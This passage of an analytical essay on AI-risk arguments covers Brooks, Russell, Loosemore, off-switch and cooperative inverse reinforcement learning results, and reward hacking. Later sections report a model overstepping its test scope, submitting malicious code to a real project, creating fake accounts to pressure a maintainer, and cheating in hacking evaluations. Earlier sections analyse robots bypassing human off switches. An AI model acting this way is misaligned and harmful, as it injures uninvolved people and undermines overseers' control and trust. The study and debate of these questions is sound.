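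Brooks gave no details of how such a program goes wrong, and it could do so in two quite different ways. Suppose it scores each ad by multiplying the chance of a click by the price the advertiser pays per click. A traveler searching for flights to Lisbon has a 2 percent chance of clicking on a flight ad worth $1, so the ad scores 2 cents. An ad for luggage, with a 1 percent chance and a price of 50 cents, scores half a cent. Once the traveler has bought a ticket, the real chance of a click on the flight ad may fall to 0.1 percent, and its score should drop to a tenth of a cent. If the program has data on searches but not purchases, it will still score the ad at 2 cents and show it again. Better data would fix this error, because the program's objective is sound and it only lacks a fact.

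Now suppose airlines pay every time the program displays an ad, and it scores ads by that payment alone. Telling it about the purchase would change nothing, because the score doesn't depend on whether the traveler needs a ticket. A more intelligent program would find more places to put the ad.

Brooks took the advertisements as a sign of stupidity, "not a sign of super capable intelligence". His remark fits a program that doesn't know the traveler has already bought a ticket, since a smarter one would probably work that out. The people who worried about misaligned values had in mind a program that tries to raise the wrong score, which greater intelligence would only help it do. Brooks accepted that badly designed evaluation functions exist but denied that anyone would ever build a superhuman machine with one.

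### The paperclip passage

Brooks illustrated the view he was rejecting by quoting someone he left unnamed "as an act of generosity". In the quoted passage, the paperclip machine may invent incredible technologies as it works, "but its decisions are still just plain dumb".

Brooks's unnamed author is Stuart Russell. The sentence appears word for word in Russell's answer to Edge's question for 2015, "What do you think about machines that think?" Brooks had answered the same question, and *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), a guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists both men. Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, which Russell signed in 2016, repeats several passages from the Edge answer. Both pieces describe a robot that learns about coffee by watching its owner's morning routine, and both retell the story of Rutherford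 and Szilard. Brooks also wrote that the author kept calling for mathematical proof that AI systems share human goals, most recently at a major AI conference in Melbourne in August 2017. Russell's Edge answer ends with a call for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values".

The word "dumb" has a particular meaning in its original setting, where Russell was distinguishing between being better at making decisions and making better decisions. A machine might maximize its utility function very well, using a perfectly accurate model of the world, and still make choices that look stupid to an ordinary person if that function were badly out of line with human values. Russell complained that AI researchers treat the utility function as something supplied from outside and say that a wrong one is not the AI system's fault. He wanted machines to learn what people value, a line of research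 he called value alignment.

Brooks used the phrase against him, writing that thinking technology might develop this way "is just plain dumb". He argued that no real program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals people had set for it without understanding the trouble it was causing those people.

A reader objected in the comments that the facts a machine needs to maximize its goal might not include facts about keeping people alive and happy. Brooks replied that the machine would have to take things from people that they would not naturally give up, so it would have to trick them, which would require understanding what they want and need. The reader conceded this but answered that the machine would still have no reason to care, an objection other critics had made at greater length.

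Brooks's reply is persuasive about what such a machine would know, but Russell had already allowed for a machine with an accurate model of the world, including its people. To rule out such a machine, Brooks would also have to show that a machine that understands the harm it does will stop doing it, and the essay doesn't argue for that.

### Proof and horses

Brooks thought case C arose because researchers had found an intellectually interesting problem and used their prominence to promote it as urgent, after which hangers-on inflated it into a threat to humanity. This may be a fair description of the publicity, but a problem that excites researchers can also be real.

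Brooks called mathematical provability "a vain hope". He argued that large teams working for years could not prove that hackers would never break into a program of 1,000 lines, so nobody would be able to prove much about large AI systems. This is a serious objection to any promise of certified safety. In the terms that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had used in 2015, a proof that a program is safe from hackers needs assumptions (φ) that cover everything an attacker might try, while a proof that a machine is aligned needs requirements (ψ) that state what people value. Nobody can verify those requirements, even for a short program.

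Researchers can prove things about a design before anyone writes the program. In Scientific American, Russell proposed that a machine's only purpose should be to realize human values, that it should begin uncertain what those values are, and that it should learn about them from people's choices. He argued that such a machine would benefit from leaving its off switch intact. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its owner would welcome an action, which would be worth 10 to the robot, and a 10 percent chance that the owner would hate it, which would be worth -20. It can act at once, or announce its plan and let the owner switch it off. If the owner would switch it off only when they hated the plan, acting at once is worth 7 on average and announcing the plan is worth 9.

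| | Owner would welcome it (90%) | Owner would hate it (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 7 |
| Let the owner decide | +10 | 0 | 9 |

The robot does better by leaving the decision to its owner, because the owner can press the switch to prevent a mistake. If the robot were certain that the owner would welcome the action, both choices would be worth 10 and it would gain nothing from the switch. This arithmetic is easy to check and holds however long the robot's program is, but it assumes that the owner presses the switch at the right moments. An engineer would also have to show that a real machine behaves like the robot in the table, and Brooks's doubts about large systems apply in full to that step.

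Brooks's good news was that people have lived with horses and put them to work for thousands of years, although horses are autonomous agents with desires of their own and superhuman strength. "And we had not a single theorem about horses," he wrote. "Still don't!"

The comparison with horses is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only a proof can make a powerful agent safe. Riders and breeders manage horses with fences, reins, training and selective breeding, and they accept some injuries. The comparison also separates Brooks from Etzioni, who was reassured by the idea that machines would have no desires. Brooks had spent his career trying to build independent creatures, and he was prepared to live alongside machines that had desires.

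The horse comparison fails on planning, the ability that matters most. Horses are stronger than people but mostly can't plan, so the stable owner stays in charge. Brooks had defined case C as machines that are superhuman at getting things done in a complex world, which includes planning. Russell liked to ask people to imagine a gorilla wondering whether its ancestors should have produced humans. In *Defining Intelligence* he admitted that this comparison is inexact too, since gorillas did not consciously design us. Designers have more say over a machine than a rider has over a horse, or than gorillas had over the first humans. Whether that is enough depends on how well designers can specify what they want, and neither comparison helps answer that.

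### The magazine version

MIT Technology Review published a shorter version, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, on 6 October 2017, according to the magazine's listing of Brooks's articles. Brooks later described it on his blog as a "more tightly edited form". It kept all seven mistakes in the same order, along with examples such as GPS, Newton's iPhone and the Frisbee photo. Brooks moved his remarks on AGI into the passage about magic. The shorter version omitted the section on the four cases, including their letter labels.

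The magazine's readers therefore missed nearly everything Brooks had written about misaligned values, including the airline advertisements, Russell's paperclips, the doubts about proof and the horses. The blog essay also mentioned paperclips in its passage on deployment, where Brooks called the story "a nutty fantasy" because people would be worrying about physical wiring for decades. Decision Management Community's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* quotes that passage from the magazine, and the quotation does not include the sentence about paperclips.

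The editing also merged two cases that the blog essay had kept apart. The magazine's introduction lists AI "that has values different from ours and might try to destroy us" among the things that are not going to happen. Brooks had originally written that pessimists who indulge in "predictions C and D" lacked imagination. In the magazine, according to a summary on an internet forum, *Artificial intelligence*, the pessimists were people who predict AI "getting out of control and killing people". The magazine version left out the machine that does harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal, and the argument was again mostly about machines that attack us, as in 2014. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) went through the magazine's list point by point without mentioning badly designed goals.

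### Does the list show that the problem is unreal, or only distant?

Brooks wrote that his seven mistakes affect judgments of both how soon each case might come about and how likely it is. But he ended his discussion of Amara's law by saying that the other six help explain why people get the timing so wrong. Most of the five mistakes he found in the misaligned-values case are about timing.

Amara's law holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The second half supports the people Brooks was criticizing, and he himself thought that AI's long-run effects were most likely being underestimated. Bostrom and Muehlhauser, who set no near date for superintelligence, could have agreed with all of this.

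The gap between performance and competence is a good reason not to fear a program that captions photos. It has little bearing on case C, in which the machine already has broad competence. People who mistake performance for competence may think such a machine is nearer than it is, but their mistake doesn't show that the machine would have acceptable goals.

Slow deployment is also a point about timing, but it limits what a machine could do in the meantime. Brooks explained in a comment that some AI researchers wrongly imagine a smart system taking over factories through the network, unaware of the old controllers and wiring in between. As long as factories look like that, a paperclip machine would need people to rewire them. However, Brooks had also argued that a machine able to subvert society would have to be good at tricking people, and such a machine could presumably get someone to do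 the wiring.

His objection to magic does bear on whether the danger is real. It is strongest against the idea that a machine could convert the reachable universe, since nobody can test a claim about unlimited power. It is weaker against a machine that is merely better than people at planning and persuasion. The objection also counts against Brooks, who wrote both that the properties of AGI are "completely unknown" and that a machine like Russell's could not exist in "any version of the real world". If AGI's properties are unknown, he could not know that such a machine is impossible. He half admitted the risk of saying "never" when he quoted Arthur C. Clarke's law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and remarked that he should perhaps be wary of it himself.

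Brooks made his best argument that misaligned machines would not lead to catastrophe in his discussion of the mistake he called Hollywood scenarios. Superintelligent machines would not arrive suddenly in a world like today's, he wrote. They would develop over time, in a world already full of other intelligences, and people would have plenty of experience by then. Bostrom, by contrast, thought the last stretch of that development might take days. Brooks illustrated his argument with case D. Before any machine wanted to get rid of us, there would be less belligerent machines, before those some really grumpy ones, and before those some that were merely annoying. In case C, the early, harmless machines would be things like his airline advertisements. Engineers would meet hundreds of badly designed evaluation functions in systems too weak to do much damage, and would learn to design better ones.

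Boing Boing's reviewer offered climate change as a counterexample, because most of it happens out of sight until the damage is everywhere. A reader of the blog had made a similar comparison, and Brooks answered that there had long been data on global warming but "no evidence at all" that superintelligent machines are possible. It was reasonable to demand evidence in 2017, but his answer did not address the reviewer's point that people can live through a gradual change without noticing where it leads. Bostrom's story of the driverless trucks raises another problem. If a machine with bad aims behaves well while it is weak, years of good experience with such machines would teach engineers to trust them.

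Gradual adjustment also depends on people doing the work. Brooks expected them to change "both the environment for new technologies and the new technologies themselves" as they went along. For machines with badly designed evaluation functions, that means finding out how to give them better ones, which is the research Russell was asking for.

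## Would a machine clever enough to understand people also do what they mean?

Brooks dismissed the paperclip machine because anything able to subvert human society would have to understand the people it was hurting. Many readers find this convincing, though it also assumes that the machine is trying to do what people want. A machine that can outwit everyone must know that nobody who orders paperclips is willing to die for them, but knowing this does not by itself give it a reason to spare them. The four researchers and their critics disagreed about what would make a machine try to do what people want.

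### Where each of them put the understanding

Brooks claimed that no machine can combine superhuman skill with a disastrously literal goal. If he was right, nobody needs to work on the problem.

Dietterich and Horvitz treated understanding what people mean as a job for engineers. They wanted a car taking a passenger to the airport to work out what the passenger meant, and they never suggested that a fast enough computer would make it do so. If engineers didn't do that work, a very capable system could still take its orders literally.

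Etzioni thought his imaginary laptop assistant deleted the dataset because it lacked common sense. This implies that an assistant that knew enough about the world would have left the files alone. He didn't promise that machines would develop common sense on their own.

Two of these views would have trouble accounting for a machine that understands the harm it does and does it anyway. Brooks's argument implies that such a machine cannot exist. Etzioni's diagnosis doesn't explain it, because the machine already has the relevant knowledge. Dietterich and Horvitz could explain it as unfinished engineering.

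### Knowing what people want and wanting it

By 2013, before any of the four published the replies described here, people who worried about superintelligence had worked out why a machine could understand what people mean and still not do it.

1. Any system that chooses between actions needs beliefs about what each action would lead to. It also needs a goal, which ranks the results.
2. What people want is a fact about the world, so it belongs with the beliefs. A machine can learn that its owner would hate to live in a jar in the same way that it learns the freezing point of water.
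3. The goal ranks results only by the things it refers to. If it refers to the number of smiling faces, the owner's horror counts only as far as it changes that number.
4. Understanding people better therefore improves the machine's predictions about them, including how they will resist, and leaves the ranking as it was.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a machine's goal is to produce as many smiling faces as possible, and its crude definition of a face accepts microscopic artificial ones. Making everyone on earth happy would score 8 billion, while covering a desert with tiny faces would score 1 trillion. The machine then learns that people would regard the desert plan as a disaster and would have an even chance of stopping it. The plan's expected score drops to 500 billion, which is still more than sixty times the score for making everyone happy. The machine has also learned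 that the plan's expected score would be higher if nobody knew about it.

The distinction between belief and desire is old. David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Swindlers are a familiar example of the distinction, since they understand what their victims want and use it against them.

Proponents of the risk agreed that giving the machine the goal of doing what people mean would work if anyone could do it. They objected that programmers have to write the goal into an early version of the machine, when it is too weak to understand what they mean and they don't fully understand their own values. By the time the machine becomes an expert on human wishes, it is already pursuing whatever the programmers managed to write down. They could add an instruction to adopt better values once it is clever enough, but they would have to specify what counts as better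 at the start, without the finished machine's help.

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates how an added safeguard can fail in the same way. It describes an imaginary device that rewinds time until its user's wish comes true. The device has a regret button, which its designers added to rule out futures the user would regret. But the device only avoids futures in which the user presses the button. When a user reaches for it, a falling, burning beam kills them before they can press it, so the safeguard doesn't rule out that future.

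In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) concluded that AI researchers should treat the choice of utility function as part of their problem, much as fusion physicists treat containment as part of theirs. He added that this would be necessary even for fairly unintelligent machines that work among people. Dietterich and Horvitz could have accepted nearly all of this, since they also thought that somebody has to design machines to obey people as well as understand them.

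### Loosemore's charge of contradiction

Loosemore (2014) made the most direct attack on the proponents' argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, a paper for an AAAI symposium. The title refers to a machine that puts everybody on a drip to maximize human pleasure. Loosemore also discussed Muehlhauser's version, in which a superintelligence rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars, and Yudkowsky's, in which a machine fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard had complained in 2006 that Yudkowsky's machine was clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one.

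Loosemore tried to turn that complaint into a proof of incoherence. He argued that any intelligent machine would know that its knowledge is incomplete, that its probabilities contain errors, and that its engineers may have made mistakes in designing its reasoning. If the programmers told it that the drip plan came from such a mistake, the machine would have to answer, in effect, "I don't care" for the story to continue. Loosemore called the assumption behind this answer the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, which holds that once the machine has reached a conclusion, no evidence can make it doubt the reasoning that led there. He argued that no coherent machine could know it is fallible and also behave as if it were not, and he expected a machine with this flaw to notice it and redesign itself.

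*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online reply, argued that Loosemore had misread Yudkowsky. The machine in Yudkowsky's story understands the protests and revises its beliefs, so it knows that its programmers regard its goal as a mistake. It carries on because nothing in its design makes it want what they want.

This reply is right about the smiling-faces machine. Unlike a belief, a goal doesn't describe anything, so no evidence can refute it. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar because sugar kept their ancestors alive, and learning this doesn't make anyone like sweets less. Loosemore's argument works only for machines whose goals already refer to human wishes. A machine whose goal is to do whatever its programmers want does contradict itself if it goes ahead with the drip after they have told it to stop, because it is ignoring evidence about its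 own goal.

Loosemore had a better point about safeguards. Yudkowsky had considered adding code that checks the machine's goals against what the programmers intended, but he warned that a machine trying to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that must consult its programmers before acting would rewire them without consulting them first. The two men were describing different designs, since Yudkowsky's machine tries to increase approval and Loosemore's obeys a rule, like the planner that Weld and Etzioni built in 1994, which could not take a forbidden action to get a better result. A rule blocks the shortcut that Yudkowsky feared, but it depends on its wording, because a machine could satisfy a rule about consulting people by asking them a misleading question.

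Loosemore also doubted that anyone would build a machine around a single statement of its goal. He preferred designs in which many simple units adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, with motives spread through the whole system and sensitive to context. He wrote that nobody had built a human-level machine of the logical kind, while about seven billion systems of the other kind, human beings, already existed. The comparison is less reassuring than he hoped, because many people understand others well and still harm them. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later version of the essay, he wrote only that a machine which repaired its own design would become "(probably) safer". Today's language models, large networks whose individual units mostly have no clear meaning, are much closer to the design he favored than to the logical machines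 he criticized, so their behavior is a fair test of his optimism.

### A robot that has to learn its goal

Russell and three Berkeley colleagues tried to use mathematics to build the missing link between understanding what people mean and doing it. They started from inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and finds the behavior that earns the most. In the inverse method, the program observes behavior and infers what reward would explain it.

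In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues pointed out two flaws in having a robot simply copy the reward it infers from watching people. First, a robot that watches people in the morning and learns that they want coffee would come to want coffee itself, which its owner doesn't want. Second, the method assumes that people act as efficiently as they can, but someone making coffee efficiently teaches the robot less than someone who explains the steps and shows it where the spare coffee is.

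Their solution is a game between a human and a robot. The human knows a quantity θ (theta), which fixes how much she values each result. The robot knows only how likely each value of θ is. At every step both of them see the state of the world, s, and each chooses an action, aᴴ for the human and aᴿ for the robot. Both then receive the same reward:

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

The robot has a fixed goal of maximizing the human's reward, which depends on θ. Anything it learns about her wishes changes its beliefs about θ, and therefore what it does. The fourth step of the proponents' argument no longer applies to such a machine.

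In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches her and can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and θ is 0.52, so she prefers paperclips only slightly. The robot starts with no idea of θ and assumes that she always makes whatever she values most.

| She makes | Worth to her | The robot infers | The robot makes | Worth to her | Total |
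|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.04 | She clearly prefers paperclips | 90 paperclips | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1.00 | She values both equally | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

Two paperclips are the better choice if she ignores the robot, but she does better overall by giving up 0.04 to show the robot that her preference is weak. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that ignoring the robot is not, in general, the best policy, so a well-designed robot should expect people to teach it.

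The calculations become very large when there are many possible wishes. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut them by an exponential factor, using the fact that the human in the game already knows everything the robot is trying to find out. Their method handled larger problems and no longer required the human to be perfectly rational. CHAI (2017), Russell's center for this research at Berkeley, described a related idea, inverse reward design, in which a machine treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted. Because designers write a reward with certain situations in mind, the machine has reason to rely on it less in unfamiliar ones.

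These methods make Dietterich and Horvitz's advice precise, but they replace the problem of specifying a goal with the problem of specifying a model of the person. A robot can learn people's wishes from their behavior only if someone gives it a model of how the two are connected. If that model assumes people always act on their real wishes, the robot will conclude from watching a smoker that he wants to keep smoking.

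### The off-switch game

Russell had explained in Scientific American that a robot unsure what its owner wants gains by leaving its off switch intact. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) turned this reasoning into a general result and looked for its limits. Their robot is considering an action, and only the human knows its value to her, U. The robot can bypass the switch and act at once, which is worth U; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and let her decide.

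If the human is rational, she allows the action exactly when its value to her, U, is above 0, so waiting for her decision is worth the larger of U and 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting at once or switching itself off, and it is better on average whenever the robot thinks the action might be good or might be bad. If she switches the robot off, it learns that the action would have hurt her, which it would not learn from a power cut.

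The result is less secure when people make mistakes. Suppose the action is worth 10 if the human wants it and −10 if she doesn't. The table gives the average value of each choice when the human always decides correctly and when she is wrong one time in ten.

| Robot's confidence that she wants it | Act at once | Switch itself off | Wait, if she never errs | Wait, if she errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
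| 60% | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

If a human errs one time in ten, a robot that is 60 percent confident in its action does much better to wait for her decision, but one that is 95 percent confident does better to bypass her. When the stakes are equal, as they are here, the robot should wait only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought bypassing a human was sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error.

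Making a robot extremely unsure of what people want isn't a good way to keep it from disabling its off switch, because the robot would then be useless to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss in usefulness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. They also noted that their robot learns about a person's wishes only from the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out more, and decide for itself.

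Understanding people better may not make a machine safer. As it learns more about them, it becomes more confident that it knows what they want, so it has less reason to let them switch it off. This does no harm if the machine is right. But if its model of people is subtly wrong, then even after years of watching them it may be both confident and mistaken, and by its own calculation it should ignore anyone who tries to switch it off.

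Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped another assumption, that the human knows everything the robot knows. In their example, a woman asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains code that suits one version or the other, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Doing nothing is worth 0.

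| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **She has version 1.0** | +3 | −5 (computer crashes) |
| **She has version 2.0** | −1 (code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, she can judge only by her version. With version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. With version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. The four cases are then worth 0, 0, −1 and 5, an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the cases are worth 3, 0, −1 and 5, an average of 1.75. The best assistant therefore bypasses her half the time, even though its only aim is to help her and she is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also proved that giving the human more information can sometimes make the assistant defer to her less. She benefits from being bypassed in this small game, but an owner who wants a guarantee that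 the machine will always ask first has to accept worse results. A superintelligence would know far more than its owner about nearly everything.

### The boat that never finished the race

Systems that pursued the wrong score were already common when the four were writing. In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a program that had learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People who play it try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way around the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

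DeepMind (2020) attributed the boat's circling to a badly designed intermediate reward. Designers often add small rewards along the way because a program learns slowly if it gets nothing until the end. Some of these designs are safe. For example, if the boat had gained a point for every meter it moved closer to the finish and lost a point for every meter it moved away, a full circle would have earned it nothing. Instead, it gained points for targets and lost none for moving away from the finish, so the best policy was to keep circling.

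OpenAI's researchers suggested letting the program copy human players, adding some human feedback, or training it on many racing games so that it would learn a "common sense" reward. They warned that the last method could also go wrong, because the program might learn that leaving the road hardly matters if the games gave only a small penalty for it.

The boat example fits what Dietterich, Horvitz and Etzioni had written but has little bearing on Brooks's argument. The program had no concept of a race, so it could not have known that it was failing to do what its designers wanted. Proponents of the risk also couldn't use it as an example of a machine that knows what people want and doesn't care, because such a machine would have to be able to describe what its designers had meant.

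### Models that could say what was wrong

The language models of 2026 can understand what people mean. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs evaluations in which models try to break into simulated computer systems. In July 2026 it reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Unlike the boat program, these models can explain the purpose of the task they are given, so their cheating is much harder to blame on missing common sense.

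The strongest evidence came from an accident that month. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking and deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and found that no harm had resulted.

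In October, AISI (2026) reported on simulated replays of the scenario. Its researchers told the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. When they asked it separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

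This is close to the machine that Brooks thought could not exist, on a much smaller scale. He was talking about a machine able to subvert a whole society, and Mythos 5 failed to mislead one maintainer. But his argument depended on the general assumption that a machine that understands the trouble it causes will avoid causing it, and that assumption failed here. The result also counts against Etzioni's diagnosis, because the model could supply the relevant common sense when asked. Loosemore had expected a system that noticed this kind of conflict to do what people intended, but Mythos 5 more often explained the conflict away.

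Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated as part of the test, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. A sympathetic reader could take this as an honest mistake. A model that really believes its targets are simulated has not knowingly hurt anyone, and being told during a test that they are real is weak evidence, since test instructions can be false. Anthropic was less generous in its September review of similar incidents, which found that its models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet, and were willing to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task".

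The proponents' argument assumed a machine with accurate beliefs and an indifferent goal. In Mythos 5, pursuing the task seems to have distorted its beliefs as well. It gave one answer about the harm when asked, but reasoned its way to another in the middle of the job. This makes it even harder to rely on understanding to keep machines in line, because a model may not act on knowledge it can state on request. Järviniemi and colleagues advised testers to count such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model seems to think the situation is simulated.

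Other results are more favorable. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models for signs that they would sabotage research and found no confirmed case. Models also don't always behave worse as they become more capable. AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models, but in October it reported that Claude models newer than Mythos 5 attacked less. These differences fit Dietterich and Horvitz's view that respect for people's intentions depends on what developers do. The newer Claude models also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of their restraint would last outside a test.

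## How did this reading feed the charge that AI-risk arguments assume one programmed goal?

Mythos 5, like other language models, acquired its behavior in training, and nobody typed a goal into it. It therefore looks very little like the best-known hypothetical dangerous machine, whose programmers gave it the goal of making paperclips. Critics have turned this difference into a general objection, the programmed-objective charge. They say that arguments about AI risk assume a machine with a single goal that its programmers wrote in, and that nobody builds real AI systems that way. A later, related objection is that language models have no goals at all.

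Etzioni, Dietterich, Horvitz and Brooks explained much of the danger from AI as faulty instructions or faulty software. The charge began with them only if the assumptions critics object to appear in what they wrote, and if later critics got those assumptions from them.

### Four claims that sound alike

People who discuss dangerous machines often run together four claims.

- **Literal instruction:** a person gives the machine an order, and it carries out the words instead of what the person meant.
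- **Badly designed score:** the machine tries to raise an evaluation function that is a poor measure of what people want.
- **Single goal:** the machine cares about one thing and gives no weight to anything else.
- **Hand-written goal:** a programmer wrote the goal down, and the machine did not learn it from data.

The charge that AI-risk arguments assume one programmed goal is right only if they assume both that an AI has a single goal and that someone wrote it by hand. Literal instructions don't imply either assumption. A passenger can give a bad order to a car that follows instructions literally, even if the car learned to drive from examples and balances speed against comfort and fuel. A badly designed score doesn't imply them either, since an advertising program can maximize a bad score that combines a dozen considerations.

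"Single goal" is also ambiguous. Engineers can write any consistent set of trade-offs as one function, so they may say a machine has a single objective even when that objective covers many concerns. The paperclip machine is unusual because its objective covers only one concern.

A machine can do damage even when it has several goals, as a hypothetical town budget shows. A program divides $90 million a year among ten services. Each extra dollar spent on a service does less good than the one before, so if the services matter equally, the best plan gives each $9 million. If the programmer leaves the fire brigade out of the objective, the program gives the other nine services $10 million each and the town has no money for fighting fires.

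Now suppose the program has no written list and instead infers what towns value from the past budgets of a hundred towns. All hundred relied on volunteer firefighters, so it learns that towns spend nothing on fire protection and produces the same plan. In the terms of Russell's 2014 argument about objectives that leave things out, n is ten and k is nine. He required only that k be smaller than n, not that it be one.

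### What the four wrote

Dietterich and Horvitz were writing about instructions taken literally. In their example, a passenger tells a self-driving car that is already running to hurry, and they did not discuss how the car got its other goals. They did not assume a single goal. They warned of attacks that tamper with the "preferences and trade-offs encoded in utility models", and a machine that makes trade-offs has more than one objective. They also did not assume that programmers write everything by hand, since they listed the behavior of systems built by machine learning among the technical challenges.

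Their phrase about humans failing to "correctly instruct" a system could also cover mistakes in writing the program. But they proposed systems that work out what people intend and ask for directions, which suggests that they meant the instructions a user gives.

Etzioni came closest to describing goals as written by hand. In the Stevens lecture he asked how anyone could explain harm to a computer, and answered that "all the computer understands is a programming language". Taken alone, the remark implies that somebody has to write every goal in code, but his next example was a plain-English order to a voice assistant to free some disk space. He also discussed programs that learn from data, warning, for example, that a lending program might copy lenders' past refusals of people of a certain sex or race, although nobody wrote a rule telling it to.

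The Quartz article Etzioni wrote with his father comes just as close to making this charge when it mentions humans programming in a machine's intentions, but it proposes guardian programs for systems that keep learning. Etzioni did not attribute a single goal to the machines that worried Bostrom. The one single-purpose machine he discussed, AlphaGo, was his example of how limited programs still were.

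Brooks made only the claim about a badly designed score in his own voice, in his remark about the airline advertisements. He did not say whether he meant an evaluation function with a poor formula or a program trained to predict the wrong thing.

The single goal in Brooks's essay comes from a sentence he quoted from Russell, which begins by supposing that "the machine's only goal" is to maximize paperclips. That sentence does not mention where the goal came from, but in his answer Brooks described a program that subverts society to achieve "goals set for it by humans". This passage comes closer than anything else the four wrote to joining a single goal with a human who sets it. Even so, Brooks did not make the programmed-objective charge. He objected that a machine so clever would understand the trouble it was causing, not that real machines have many goals or learn them.

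### The proponents' own wording

Brooks stopped quoting Russell's 2015 Edge answer just before the paragraph in which Russell objected to utility functions supplied from outside the system. Russell wrote that people hold one another to a higher standard, since they expect a person to learn what is desirable as well as how the world works.

Russell wanted machines to meet that standard and gave reasons for thinking they could. Most of what people have written or filmed records what they do and how others feel about it, so machines would have plenty to learn from, and they could share what they learned. Companies would have an economic reason to solve the problem once robots were operating among people. He also thought that learning human values did not look intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. In this piece, then, Russell wanted his field to give up the habit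 of writing goals by hand.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell wrote that the utility function is "presumably" specified by the human designer. Two years later, in their reply to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review, he and Dafoe located the risk in deploying an optimization process "more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives". The word "objectives" is plural, so they did not assume a single goal, but critics are right that they assumed people specify the goals.

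Dafoe and Russell credited the problem to a 1960 work by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener had earlier given a warning that wasn't limited to goals people specify. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he compared a dangerous machine to a genie "which can learn and can make decisions on the basis of its learning". Pinker quotes the sentence in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* as an early statement of the value-alignment problem. Wiener's machine would be under no obligation to decide as people would have decided, and he didn't mention programmers getting a goal wrong. He had therefore stated the general worry about machines that learn decades before critics objected that it covered only machines that don't learn.

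The idea of a single goal comes mainly from Bostrom. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reproduces his original wording, in which people fail to give a superintelligence the goal of philanthropy and end up with one "whose top goal is the manufacturing of paperclips". A machine with a top goal may also have lesser goals. By 2014 Bostrom was describing an AI "whose only goal" was paperclips, a version that is simpler to explain and easier to attack.

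Other writers referred to programming explicitly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, repeating the example as Eliezer Yudkowsky used it, described an AI "whose programming" directs its vast intelligence toward "one goal only". Chen's "bad programming" summary appeared on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's own website. In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, Menezes (2016) described a machine guided only by the number of paperclips it had made. He added that someone could improve the utility function in many ways and still leave a loophole too complicated for people to foresee.

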